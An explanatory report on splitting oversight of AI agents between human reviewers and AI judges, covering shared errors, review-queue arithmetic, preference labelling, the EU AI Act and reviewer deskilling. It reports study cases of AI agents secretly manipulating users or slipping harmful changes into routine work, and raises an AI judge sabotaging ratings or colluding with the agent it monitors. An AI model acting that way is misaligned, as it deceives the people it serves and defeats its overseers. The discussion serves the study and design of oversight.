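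The company can detect some shared mistakes without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues give both judges pairs of statements of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If both judges accept both statements, they have made the same mistake. Suppose they both accept the false statement in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those pairs they also both accept the true one. The test shows a shared error rate of at least 6%, but it misses the other four pairs, in which at least one judge also rejected the true statement and so was wrong without contradicting itself.

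People seem to be more independent of one another than AI models are. Kohli estimates that panels of ten people provide as much information as 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. The comparison favours people, because their own majority view defined the right answers. People's mistakes also overlap with AI's, which limits how much a person adds as a second judge. The published percentages imply that the human majority and GPT-5-mini were both wrong on 22% of Xu and colleagues' questions, when about 16% would be expected if their errors were unrelated.

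### What people and an AI caught in deception cases

In one set of deception transcripts, called Hidden Agenda, an AI tutor secretly tried to get a user to do something risky. When only the human raters were right, the tutor was usually manipulating the user socially, for example by steering the conversation towards someone's email address. When only GPT-5-mini was right, the danger was technical, for example a suspicious link presented as a learning resource.

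In SHADE-Arena, people caught behaviour that resembled familiar kinds of fraud. GPT-5-mini caught harmful changes within routine work, such as a wrong amount in an allocation. Catching these changes required checking every action against the instructions.

A reasonable interpretation is that people draw on a lifetime of dealing with others, some of whom tried to take advantage of them. That gives them the practice and feedback that Kahneman and Klein look for in an expert. Comparing fourteen operations with a specification mostly takes patience, and boredom doesn't affect software. If this is right, the company should ask its engineers whether the agent's messages seem manipulative and leave the line-by-line comparison to the AI judge.

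The evidence for this division is still thin. The researchers found the pattern by reading the disagreements afterwards, and GPT-5-mini was wrong about fewer than one in five of the Hidden Agenda transcripts, so they had few cases to read. In SHADE-Arena, people and the AI disagreed on 60% of transcripts, not far above the 50% expected if both had flipped coins. Calling every SHADE-Arena transcript suspicious would have been right 67% of the time, more often than either the human raters or GPT-5-mini. Shi and colleagues had mixed results when they tried routing cases by patterns like these. GPT-5-mini is a small model from 2025, and a stronger one may be better at recognising manipulation.

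### When correctness depends on what people want

For some judgments, the right answer depends only on what people want. Whether a reply about a refund matches the policy is a question of fact, but whether a quick reply is better than a checked one a day later depends on what customers prefer. Jain and colleagues say that human preferences define a set of cases on which people are "definitionally more accurate" than AI.

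This is true of people as a group, but it doesn't make any particular reviewer accurate. Suppose 70% of customers would rather wait. A reviewer with typical tastes who answers from personal preference has a 70% chance of agreeing with the majority, but an AI judge that has learned from a good survey could always agree with it. People can also be wrong about their own wishes when tired or rushed. Their choices can change with the wording of the question, as the physicians' did when they heard about survival instead of death.

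The argument for prediction can also apply to oversight itself. A committee that reviews an AI's proposals turns inputs into decisions, and a good enough model could predict those decisions. If the predictions were reliable, holding the meeting would add no information and might even do harm, because someone can manipulate a real committee.

The difficulty is knowing whether the prediction is reliable. The only direct way to check is to ask real people about some of the cases and compare their answers with the prediction. Values also change, so a model that predicted last year's committee well may not predict this year's. When a situation is entirely new, people may have no settled opinion to predict until they have discussed it. Asking people therefore remains necessary, but a well-chosen sample of cases may be enough.

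So the company's customers should help set the trade-off between speed and checking, and the AI judge can then apply it to thousands of answers. Having whichever reviewer is available decide each case would be slower and would probably represent the customers less well.

### Whether people's advantages will last

In 2026 several of the Google DeepMind researchers who had worked on combining human and AI judgment left to found Sampura Research, a London nonprofit with $11 million in initial funding from Coefficient Giving. Its first goal is to build better judges, which may be people, AI systems or combinations of the two. The founders expect AI to match or exceed people on most tasks, but expect people to have complementary strengths for many years.

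Jain and colleagues set out three reasons in their earlier paper:

- AI abilities are uneven, so people may still do better on particular cases even where AI is better on average.
- People's values change, and AI systems can't be sure what people want in entirely new situations without consulting them.
- An AI judge might itself try to sabotage the rating process. People can do this too, but societies have long experience of guarding institutions against dishonest people.

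The opposing argument is that the first advantage is shrinking. People have lost, or nearly lost, their lead in forecasting and in learning unfamiliar games, and Shi and colleagues had to discard many datasets because AI already did too well on them. Jain and colleagues themselves call AI outperforming human–AI teams "the default trajectory" and add that, if this happens, there will be little reason to keep people in most decisions.

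On tasks with checkable answers, the evidence favours the opposing case. The argument about trust is harder to dismiss because it doesn't depend on people being more accurate. If a company can't rule out that its AI judge shares a bad goal with the agent it oversees, the judge's high score on ordinary cases gives little reason to trust it. A less accurate human check may be worth having because it can fail for different reasons. This argument supports keeping some people in oversight, but it gives no particular reason to have a person approve every command.

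### Accuracy and authority

The person who would judge a case most accurately isn't always entitled to decide it. A doctor may predict better than a patient how an operation will turn out, but the patient can still refuse it. Voters can choose a policy that experts correctly expect to fail. In both cases, people have the right to decide because their own life or society is at stake, and predicting the outcome better doesn't give someone else that right.

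In November 2026, AI company leaders publicly debated whether people should willingly step aside for AI (Mills, 2026, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*). *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI warned against a "handover" of society or a loss of "agency and control".

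In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) quotes a reply by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who called it absurd to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will. Amodei wrote that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". He distinguished AI governing people from AI carrying out tasks such as driving a car. Wang, Altman and Amodei are senior executives at competing companies, so each had a commercial reason to appear the most responsible.

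Amodei's argument is about authority, and it would apply even if an AI governed more competently than people do. Anthropic has also given a reason based on accuracy. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, it tells them not to undermine appropriate human oversight during the current phase of AI development, because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. That reason would weaken if researchers found a reliable way to verify a model's values, but Amodei's would not. Somebody who accepts both should therefore expect AI to take over more of the checking without gaining the right to choose the goals.

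People can have authority over a decision without making each prediction themselves. They can decide how heavily to weigh each kind of mistake, choose which actions always need consent, and keep the power to stop the system, while an AI judge applies their rules. But this authority is of little use if they can't see what the system is doing or don't have time to object. Anthropic's testers had full authority to refuse the dangerous commands, yet they let most of them through.

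Authority also belongs to particular people. Somebody owns the files in the deletion request, and the engineer on duty may have no more right to delete them than the AI judge does. If the owner wants to keep a folder, the company should keep it, even if the AI judge correctly predicts that nobody will ever open it.

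## A procedure for dividing oversight tasks

The owner of a folder can decide what happens to it, and the company's managers can decide how much risk to accept, but somebody still has to check thousands of individual cases. The procedure below for dividing that work draws on studies of bail, medicine, fact-checking and AI judges. These studies give some support to each step, but none tested the steps together.

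1. Define the verdict and estimate the cost of each kind of error, which gives the threshold for blocking.
2. Sort tasks by the state of the evidence. Count the cases with known outcomes, check how closely new cases resemble them, and find out how people produced the records.
3. Have people and the AI judge assess the same cases separately, without seeing each other's verdicts.
4. Set a default. Whoever makes the less costly mistakes decides, and where no test is possible, the company chooses the action that does least harm if it is wrong.
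5. Write down the exceptions in advance: which cases go to a person, who may override the AI judge, and for what reasons.
6. Audit a random sample, including cases on which everyone agreed.
7. Repeat the test when the model, its instructions or the task changes.

### How many cases a test needs

Suppose a reviewer and the AI judge give pass-or-fail verdicts on the same cases. When they agree, they are both right or both wrong, so only their disagreements show who is better. If the better party is right in a share *s* of the disagreements, the number of disagreements that gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% significance level, is about

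(0.98 + 0.84 · √(*s*(1 − *s*)))² / (*s* − 0.5)².

For a 60:40 split, this comes to about 200 disagreements. If the two disagree on a fifth of cases, the company has to test about 1,000 cases.

| Split of disagreements | Disagreements needed | Cases, if they disagree on 20% | Cases, if they disagree on 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70:30 | 50 | 250 | 1,000 |
| 60:40 | 200 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| 55:45 | 780 | 3,900 | 15,600 |

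If a reviewer and an AI judge disagree on 200 of 1,000 cases, and one is right on 120 of those and the other on 80, their accuracy differs by four percentage points, enough to matter to most companies. Auditors only have to settle the 200 disagreements to find out which is more accurate. They should also check some of the other 800 cases for mistakes that the reviewer and the AI judge share.

Ruling out rare errors takes even more testing. If the AI judge makes no mistakes in *n* cases, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. With 300 cases, that is 1%. If approving a harmful command is 1,000 times as bad as delaying a harmless one, the judge should block any command with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful. The company would need about 3,000 approvals without a mistake to show that the risk from approved commands is below that threshold.

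The argument that people should judge cases with little data is hard to test, because where data are sparse, evidence about who judges better is sparse too. On the twelve oxygen answers, the therapist and the AI judge might disagree three times. Even if the therapist were right all three times, someone flipping a coin would do as well one time in eight. The company may still be right to trust the therapist, but it needs reasons from outside these twelve answers, such as the therapist's twenty years of home visits. Anyone who wants to give the job to the AI needs outside reasons too.

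### A worked review queue

Suppose the company has 250 hours of human review time a month and four kinds of work to check. All the figures in this example are invented.

**Routine fact-checks.** The chatbot makes 20,000 statements a month that a person could check against the product catalogue. Each check takes four minutes, so checking them all would take 1,333 hours. In a test on 1,000 statements, the AI judge gets 910 right and the reviewers get 850 right. They disagree on 200, and the AI judge is right on 130 of those, so it becomes the default for these checks.

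The company then tests 300 statements from the tenth on which the AI judge is least confident. Reviewers get 216 of these right and the AI judge gets 180. Sending reviewers the whole tenth, or 2,000 statements a month, would add about 240 correct verdicts and take 133 hours. If a wrong verdict costs $20, this saves $36 per hour of review, only slightly more than the $30 an hour a reviewer costs.

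The agent proposes 600 code changes a month. Holding one back costs $200 and merging a faulty one costs $6,000, so the company should hold a change when the chance of a fault is above about 3%. Engineers plant faults in 200 of 400 test changes. The AI judge flags 170 of the faulty changes and 20 of the sound ones. Engineers who don't know which changes are faulty flag 130 of the faulty changes and 10 of the sound ones.

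If 5% of real changes are faulty, a change that the AI judge passes has a 0.9% chance of a fault, and one that it flags has a 31% chance. The company can merge the passed changes and hold the flagged ones. A flagged change that an engineer approves still has a 14% chance of a fault, so engineers should repair flagged changes rather than release them as they are.

An engineer can also read the changes that the AI judge passed, which takes 20 minutes and costs $40 per change. This saves an average of $24 for an ordinary change and $103 for a change to the payment system, where a fault costs $20,000. Engineers should therefore read only the payment changes, where the reading saves more than it costs. The estimates are based on the assumptions that engineers and the AI judge make unrelated mistakes and that the planted faults resemble real ones, so the true savings are probably smaller.

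Staff discover a new kind of misuse, in which scammers get the chatbot to write fake delivery notices. They have confirmed twelve examples, and a filter flags 300 similar conversations a month. Nobody knows yet whether reviewers or the AI judge will be better at recognising the scam. In the meantime, the chatbot can decline to write delivery notices, which inconveniences few honest customers.

An employee who has worked on fraud writes a description of the scam. A reviewer and the AI judge then assess each conversation separately, and a second person settles the disagreements. If the reviewer and the judge disagree on a fifth of the conversations, or 60 a month, the company will need more than three months to collect 200 disagreements, and the scammers may well have changed their method by then.

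**Scores from a suspect benchmark.** The company wants a new coding agent, and two candidates score 78% and 74% on a public benchmark of 500 tasks. Engineers look at 50 of the tasks and find that eight have faulty tests, and some of the answers have been online for years. Neither a person nor an AI judge can tell from these scores which agent is better. The company should run both agents on 250 old bugs from its private code, after engineers spend ten minutes checking the tests for each bug. If the agents' results differ on a fifth of the bugs, those 50 bugs are enough to detect a 70:30 split between the agents but not a 60:40 one.

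| Work for people | Cases a month | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Least-confident fact-checks | 2,000 | 133 |
| Payment changes that the AI judge passed | 100 | 33 |
| Repairs to flagged code changes | 83 | 42 |
| Suspected misuse, with second opinions | 360 | 60 |
| Private coding test | 250 | 42 |
| Random audit | 220 | 20 |

This adds up to 330 hours, and the company has 250. Pugnana and colleagues prove that the best rule for limited reviewer time is to send people the cases with the largest expected gain, but this rule assumes that every request takes the same time to review. Here a payment change takes five times as long as a fact-check, so the company should compare gains per hour. Reading payment changes saves about $309 an hour and fact-checks save $36, so the company should cut the fact-checks from 2,000 to 800.

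It is better to keep the 20 hours for the random audit fixed, even though the audit would be cut first by this measure, because the other estimates depend on it.

### Auditing and retesting

An audit of 200 fact-checks a month can detect only large changes in the AI judge's error rate. If the judge is wrong about 9% of statements, auditors will usually find between 10 and 26 mistakes a month. A rise to 15% would produce about 30 and stand out, but a rise to 10% would take many months to detect.

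The company can get more from the same human effort by combining the audit with the AI judge's verdicts on everything else. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, proposes a design in which an AI rates every case and people rate only some. The design includes a way to calculate how many human and AI ratings a study needs, and it assigns more human ratings to the kinds of case where the AI's ratings are less predictable. According to Tan and colleagues' analysis, a large gap between human and AI ratings isn't itself a reason to collect more human ratings. For example, if the AI judge always scores answers two points too high, the company can subtract two points from each score.

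Collecting more verdicts from an AI judge can't make up for not knowing its error rates. *The RAT* (2026) measured this with systems that look up documents before answering. The AI judges recognised most successes but also passed many failures, so they overstated how often the systems succeeded. A large number of their verdicts could not replace even a modest number of human ones.

For example, suppose an AI judge passes 73% of all answers, including 95% of good ones and somewhere between 30% and 50% of bad ones. Then 66% of all answers are good if the judge passes 30% of bad ones, but only 51% are good if it passes 50%. Running the judge on another million answers would not narrow that range, but a few hundred human checks of bad answers would narrow it considerably.

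Retesting after a model change takes less work than the original test, because the company already has 1,000 fact-checks with reviewers' verdicts and can run the new AI judge on them in minutes. If the new judge disagrees with the old one on 5% of them, auditors have about 50 disagreements to settle, which is enough to detect a 70:30 split in favor of one judge. The company should also add fresh cases from the monthly audit.

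### How AI developers divide preference labels

AI developers already divide one oversight task, judging which of two chatbot answers is better, between people and AI. They collect these preference labels for many thousands of pairs and use them to train a reward model, which scores new answers during the chatbot's training. Human labels are expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to ask people about only some of the pairs. *Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda et al., 2024) trains a model to predict how well a reward model would perform if trained on each mixture of human and AI labels, then chooses the mixture with the best prediction.

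*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to find an AI labeler's probable mistakes. GPT-4o chooses the better answer in every pair, and the researchers train a reward model on those choices. They then rank the pairs by how much higher the reward model scores the chosen answer than the rejected one. Where the gap is large, GPT-4o's choice usually matches people's. People label pairs near the bottom of the ranking, where the reward model scores the two answers about equally or scores the rejected one higher. At the very bottom, the researchers reverse GPT-4o's choice without human review. They repeat the process for several rounds and give the human labels extra weight.

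On a set of chatbot conversations, GPT-4o's choices matched the human labels 74.7% of the time. After people had labelled 6% of the pairs, the reward model's choices matched the human labels 89.6% of the time. Labelling the same number of random pairs improved agreement far less.

These figures measure agreement with people, so they can't show whether people or GPT-4o judged better. The human labels may have been imperfect, because a chatbot trained on the mixed labels beat a baseline in 58.1% of comparisons, while one trained entirely on human labels beat it in 55.7%. Xu and colleagues think their method filtered out some careless human labels. However, Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged these comparisons, so the difference may partly reflect an AI's preferences.

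Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HyPAC*, offer a guarantee about errors. Their method uses two thresholds to divide cases among a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a person, according to how uncertain the AI is. It tries many pairs of thresholds on *m* test cases and keeps the cheapest pair for which

*e* + 1.645 · √(*e*(1 − *e*)/*m*) ≤ *ε*,

where *e* is the observed error rate and *ε* is the highest error rate the user will accept. (This is the version for right-or-wrong answers with 95% confidence.) With a limit of 5%, an observed error rate of 3.5% in 1,000 cases is good enough, because the left side comes to 4.5%. An error rate of 3% in 100 cases is not, because the left side comes to 5.8%. On one set of mathematics problems, the method cut the cost of labelling by 78.51% and kept errors below 5%.

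The guarantee holds only if new cases come from the same source as the test cases. Zeng and colleagues also treat the human label as correct, so in their calculations sending a case to a person can never add an error. In the company's fact-checks, reviewers were right 85% of the time and the AI judge 91%, so sending more statements to people could increase the actual number of errors even though the method would show a decrease.

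Human labels may be the right target for questions of taste. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* proposes sending uncertain cases to a stronger AI, which may be better for questions of fact. A strong AI judge costs more to run than a reward model but handles unfamiliar inputs better. The company could add a strong judge between its ordinary AI judge and its reviewers, after testing it on the same cases.

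### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Companies in Europe may soon have less freedom to choose who oversees their AI systems. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include those that sift job applications. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override or ignore it, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on its output.

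These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, lists one finished standard, on quality management. The others are still in preparation.

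Article 14 gives people the power to intervene, but it doesn't generally require them to approve each output. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database. Two competent people must each confirm a match before anyone acts on it, unless this requirement is disproportionate under the law for policing, migration, border control or asylum.

A company could probably follow both Article 14 and the procedure above by letting the AI judge decide most cases and allowing only trained staff to override it, as long as they could override any decision. A rule that nobody may overrule the AI would conflict with the law, however accurate the AI was. Adding a person doesn't exempt a company from these duties either. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), a high-risk system remains high-risk under the Commission's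 guidelines even if a person is involved in its decisions.

Article 14's weak point is its clause about awareness. Google DeepMind's fact-checkers relied too much on the AI's verdict even though they saw a warning that it could be wrong. The article also doesn't require measuring whether people's overrides improve decisions, so a firm could satisfy it with overseers like the bail judges, most of whom did worse than the algorithm they were free to overrule.

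### Keeping reviewers skilled and available

The duty to let people take over also assumes that they still know how to do the job. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that operators of an automated plant need the most skill when something goes wrong and they have to step in, but automation has taken away the daily practice that kept them skilled.

A study of colonoscopy in Poland appeared to show this happening to doctors. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked at how often 19 experienced doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, when they worked without AI. *Augmentation or erosion* reports that the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before their clinics introduced an AI that points out suspicious growths, and in 22.4% of 648 examinations in the three months afterwards.

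The study compared two periods without assigning anyone at random, so a change in the patients could explain some or all of the fall. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, similarly warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used a similar AI, and measured how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Six experienced doctors found one in 28.3% of examinations before using the AI and 27.2% after they stopped. For seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI and then fell to 36.3% without it, but the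 trial found no lasting change after adjusting for differences between patients.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. The margin of error for the experienced Norwegian doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues give good reason to doubt that skill loss is inevitable, but they can't rule out a moderate loss.

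In both countries the doctors kept examining patients themselves. The company's reviewers would lose much more practice, because the AI judge would take over most fact-checks completely. They would also see mainly difficult cases and could forget what an ordinary one looks like. The random audit helps with both problems by giving them a regular supply of ordinary statements to check. Reviewers should judge each statement before seeing the AI's verdict, and find out soon afterwards whether they were right.

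Reviewers' attention runs out before their paid hours do. This happened to Anthropic's testers, who missed dangerous commands more often as a session went on. If the company's reviewers tire in the same way, their 250 hours of work include far fewer hours of careful review. The company can check this by planting cases with known answers at different times of day and comparing reviewers' accuracy.

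Even fully skilled and attentive reviewers could not replace the AI judge if it failed, because checking all 20,000 of the chatbot's statements would take more than five times the company's monthly review hours. The company needs another plan for that month, such as having the chatbot quote the catalogue word for word and pass every other question to the shop.
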